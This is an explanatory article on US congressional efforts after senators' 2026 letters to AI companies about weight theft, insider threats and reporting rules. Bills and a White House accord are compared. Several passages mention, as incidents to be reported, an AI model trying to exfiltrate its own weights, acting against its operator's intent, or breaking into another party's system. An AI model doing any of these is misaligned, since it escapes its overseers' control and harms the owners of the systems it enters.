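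Opponents can point out that in the first hours after a break-in, the people who would write the report are also trying to stop the thief, and their early findings are often wrong. The senators' question also covers suspected theft, and many suspicious log entries turn out to be harmless. If companies reported every one, officials would have trouble spotting the real thefts.

A report can be valuable to a spy because it may describe which defences failed and what the company still doesn't know. Chinese hackers had broken into agencies across the federal government by August 2026, so a badly protected collection of these reports could help the same people who stole the weights. A public notice would also alert the thief that the company has noticed him. The state laws' confidentiality rules and the Attorney General's power to delay an SEC filing partly address these risks.

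A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could also discourage it from looking. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through billions of old runs, and a company facing heavy fines for what it found might search less thoroughly. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts when a company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. This only partly avoids the problem, because a company that never searches won't have those facts. A law could reduce the problem by protecting companies that search and report promptly, and by requiring companies to keep and review the logs of their most capable models.

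The burden of reporting is easiest to justify under a narrow rule. A company could be required to tell the FBI or CISA, in confidence, within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes that someone has copied a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The first notice could be a few lines, with details to follow. The state laws already let companies amend their reports. They also let a company meet its state duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, if the state approves that rule. The 72-hour rule would produce few reports, because companies would rarely have good reason to believe that a whole model had been copied.

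If a company's model breaks into someone else's system, the company should first contact the system's owner instead. The owner needs to know at once so that it can close the hole and find out what the model took or changed. The company should reach someone there who can act, and should say plainly that its own model got in.

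## What has come of the letters?

As of 5 December 2026, none of the nine companies appears to have published a reply to Grassley and Banks, and the senators don't appear to have released one. The companies may have answered in private. No hearing, committee report or bill seems to cite the letters. But Banks went on to ask the Trump administration similar questions. Then, in October, he and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report much of what he and Grassley had asked about in April.

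### What a senator can compel

A company can legally ignore a senator's letter, but large companies usually answer because the sender votes on their taxes, contracts and regulation. A knowingly false answer can be a crime if the letter is part of a committee's investigation, so a company's lawyers have good reason to cut anything they can't verify.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Under the Judiciary Committee's rules, Grassley, as chair, would have needed either the consent of the committee's top member from the other party or a committee vote to issue one. In November 2023 the committee subpoenaed the chief executives of Discord, Snap and X to testify about the sexual exploitation of children online. Mark Zuckerberg, who received one of the April letters, agreed to appear without a subpoena.

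If a company defies a subpoena, the full Senate can vote to ask a court to enforce it or to refer the case to prosecutors. A conviction for contempt of Congress can bring up to a year in jail. A company generally can't refuse just because the answer contains trade secrets. But this process takes months and needs votes from both parties or a united majority, and there's no public sign that Grassley tried it.

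Even a company that answered in full would have good reasons to keep its answers private. It would help a thief to know how many people can copy the weights, which systems the company monitors, and which attackers it doesn't think it can stop. Publishing the number of Chinese employees could cause trouble with people who thought any number was too high, and with employees who suspected the company was sorting them by nationality.

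The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so reporters can't use it to get the replies from the senators' offices. But a senator could read an answer aloud on the Senate floor, and the Constitution would protect him from a lawsuit. A cautious company might therefore prefer to brief the senators' staff in person.

Axios reported on 28 April, the day before the letters went out, that Congress had been holding classified briefings with leading AI firms. Those briefings can't have been replies to the letters, and nothing public shows that they covered the same questions. But if companies later answered the senators in a classified setting, the public might not find out for decades.

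In a House investigation, two committees followed up letters to companies and produced a report. According to MeriTalk, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, began by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They published their findings on 20 November, as announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report covers American companies' use of Chinese models, so it doesn't answer the senators' questions about spies. It also has a classified annex, according to the copy from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

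### Banks turns to the administration

On 13 May, at least a week before the companies' answers were due, Banks wrote to five senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. His office published the letter as *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), but the copy at Punchbowl News (2026) is dated 14 May.

He asked how a company should notify the government if China stole an advanced model's weights, or if a model tried to exfiltrate its own. These are close to questions 7 and 8 in the April letters, but there he had asked about the companies' policies, and now he was asking which incidents the government should require them to report. He also asked what would happen if a company decided "for financial or political reasons" not to share information it had agreed to share voluntarily, a risk that also applies to the companies'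 answers to his own letters.

On 5 August he wrote to Bessent again, this time about undisclosed models, which a company has trained but not released. Among other things, he asked how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful ones. In question 3 he had asked the companies whether they could protect their weights, and they had an interest in saying yes. An answer from the government would be more independent if officials had tested the companies' defences and not just asked about them.

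Senator Jim Banks also asked how a "FINRA for AI" would deal with undisclosed models, according to his office. FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. A similar body for AI could inspect a company's security without publishing its findings, which might avoid some of the companies' objections to answering senators. The body would need inspectors who understood the systems, and those inspectors would become targets for spies themselves.

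In each letter Banks requested a staff briefing within 60 days, which meant by mid-July for the first and 4 October for the second. His office doesn't appear to have announced either briefing.

### The October bill

Banks and Gillibrand's Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act is the closest thing to a legislative follow-up to the letters. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

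| What the senators asked in April | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| How the company vets and monitors staff (question 1) | A report on its policies, practices and security measures |
| How many people have access to weights (question 4) | A report on who has access to weights and training |
| How many PRC nationals it employs, and which roles they can't hold (questions 5 and 6) | No separate requirement that Vincent mentions |
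| Whether it would report a theft (question 7) | Notice to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery |
| Whether it would report a model that acts against its operator's intent (question 8) | A report on past cases, and notice of worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that it is material |

Companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Over a year or two, that would show how the number of people with access was changing, which the senators had also wanted to know. The missing headcount of PRC nationals may matter less if "who has access" means a list of names, because the Pentagon could then probably find out their nationalities itself.

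The deadlines match those in an earlier and much broader bill that Gillibrand introduced in June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). Unlike the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, that bill would require a Pentagon contractor to report a theft of weights even if nobody had been hurt. The contractor would also have to report credible evidence of an attempted theft, a model's attempt to exfiltrate its own weights, and a foreign adversary's attempts to get in through "compromised personnel" or "covert affiliations". The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees, so Congress would usually hear of a theft within about ten days of its discovery.

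Deciding which attempts count is the hard part. The 2024 phishing emails to OpenAI's staff would probably have counted, but a company the size of Google must face state hackers constantly. Gillibrand's June bill would require the Pentagon to publish guidance with examples of what counts, and that guidance would largely determine whether the reports were useful.

The main weakness of the October bill is that its coverage depends on which companies sell to the Pentagon, although foreign intelligence services may also steal from companies without defence contracts. Vincent reports that eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, agreed in May to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic wasn't among them because it had a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Some of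 the eight might also fall below the $100 million threshold.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is probably the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes nearly every year. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, a summary of a television interview, describes an insider-threat reporting provision that Banks worked on for the defence bill. The provision isn't guaranteed a place in the final text. In July, Banks did get his limits on exports of advanced AI chips into the Senate's version, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Those limits would also make stolen weights harder to use.

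### Grassley and the people inside

Grassley doesn't appear to have followed up the letters in public, but a bill he had introduced a year earlier addresses some of the same concerns. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025 would stop companies from punishing staff who report certain AI dangers to the government or to their managers. These dangers include security lapses that could let a foreign government or anyone else steal advanced AI technology. An employee fired for making such a report could seek reinstatement and twice the lost pay. The bill doesn't appear to have become law.

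Grassley's bill could get Congress a more candid answer to question 3 than a letter can. A chief executive is unlikely to tell a senator about a flaw like the one a former OpenAI researcher described to Harris and Harris. Under the bill, an engineer who found such a flaw could, in theory, report it without risking her career. She would still have to prove that her employer had retaliated, and colleagues might guess who had talked.

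### What help have companies had?

Anthropic answered much of question 9 in March 2025, a year before the senators asked it. It asked the White House for channels, some of them classified, through which intelligence agencies and AI companies could share warnings, as well as faster security clearances for people in the industry and new federal security standards. Outside experts have suggested that companies may also need government help with vetting, secure sites and counterintelligence.

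| Kind of help | What the government has done |
|---|---|
| Warnings about attackers | Published an advisory on distillation in September 2026 |
| Vetting of staff | Published general guidance on insider threats, but no known vetting service for AI companies |
| Security standards | Ordered a framework for Pentagon contractors and guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Secure sites and counterintelligence | No public programme on the scale experts want |

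The standards come from the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the physical and digital security of AI systems, covering insider threats and the poisoning of training data. The Pentagon must then apply the resulting practices to its AI contractors, through its procurement rules or in some similar way. According to Lawfare, section 6601 also requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states.

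These measures fit the senators' concerns well, but it isn't clear how demanding they will be. Congress told the Pentagon to weigh better security against slower AI development. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy memo that included the phrase "speed wins". Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favour speed over security too, and suggest that Congress may have to check its work persistently. A status update was due to the defence committees on 16 June, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published it.

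Lawmakers have also proposed an amendment to the next defence bill, posted on the House Rules Committee site, that would require the Pentagon's AI office to prepare strategies to protect both model weights and "core insights" from nation-states. Few other proposals cover core insights. A bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The House Homeland Security Committee's report devotes about five pages of recommendations to sharing threat information and strengthening defences, more than to any other subject.

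A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or one another, but Congress has extended those protections only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want them to last until 2035. If the protections lapsed, an AI company could still call the FBI about a break-in, but its lawyers might take longer to decide what it could say.

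### The White House accord

The administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

| Recipient of an April letter | Among the accord's six companies? | In the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements? |
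|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes, through SpaceX | Yes, through SpaceX |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | No | No |

The accord therefore covers five of the nine recipients, plus Nvidia, which the senators didn't write to. It leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres also hold other companies' models. The two youngest companies are in neither arrangement, though they probably have fewer security staff than the larger companies.

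An outside auditor could do more than a letter because it could inspect a company's systems instead of relying on the company's description. It is still unclear whether the accord's auditors will check how the companies protect their weights. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies have to hire their auditors, so they may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what those auditors should check. Nothing published so far commits the companies to sharing the results with Congress, and Banks's worry in May about companies that change their minds applies here too.

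### What changes in January

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Grassley will then lose the Judiciary Committee's chair and the power to call hearings and start the process for a subpoena. He and Banks can keep writing letters. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Banks's October bill has a better chance of passing than most Republican proposals, because Gillibrand will be in the majority and sits on the Armed Services Committee. Grassley's whistleblower bill also has a Democratic sponsor, Chris Coons, who sits on the Judiciary Committee. President Trump could still veto either bill.

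Leading Democrats share the concern about China but have mostly focused on other parts of it. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, has concentrated on chips. In July she used a legal power to demand government information about how export controls are enforced, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The power is unusual because she could use it while in the minority, when she couldn't have issued a subpoena by herself. It applies to the government's information, so it wouldn't have helped Grassley and Banks get answers from companies.

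Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has focused on hacking with AI. In November she and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to lead a national effort against it. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that the country's defences "are not keeping pace". Cantwell also disagrees with Banks about diplomacy. She and 16 colleagues want a formal agreement with China on developing and testing frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. In May Banks had rejected anything like an arms control treaty because he expected China to cheat. He would discuss only measures that the United States would want to take anyway.

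The sharpest difference is over foreign staff. In an August letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), Gillibrand, Coons, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner and Mark Kelly objected to the secretive way the administration had restricted Anthropic's models in June. They asked which legal powers the administration would use to limit access for foreign nationals in the United States, and wanted Congress to legislate clear rules. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models.

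Under these Democrats, Congress is therefore more likely to pursue the April questions about thefts and uncontrolled models than the question of how many Chinese employees the companies have. Republicans could still support such a law. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September Todd Young, an Indiana Republican like Banks, pressed the White House for more oversight of AI and warned of attacks on hospitals and electric grids.
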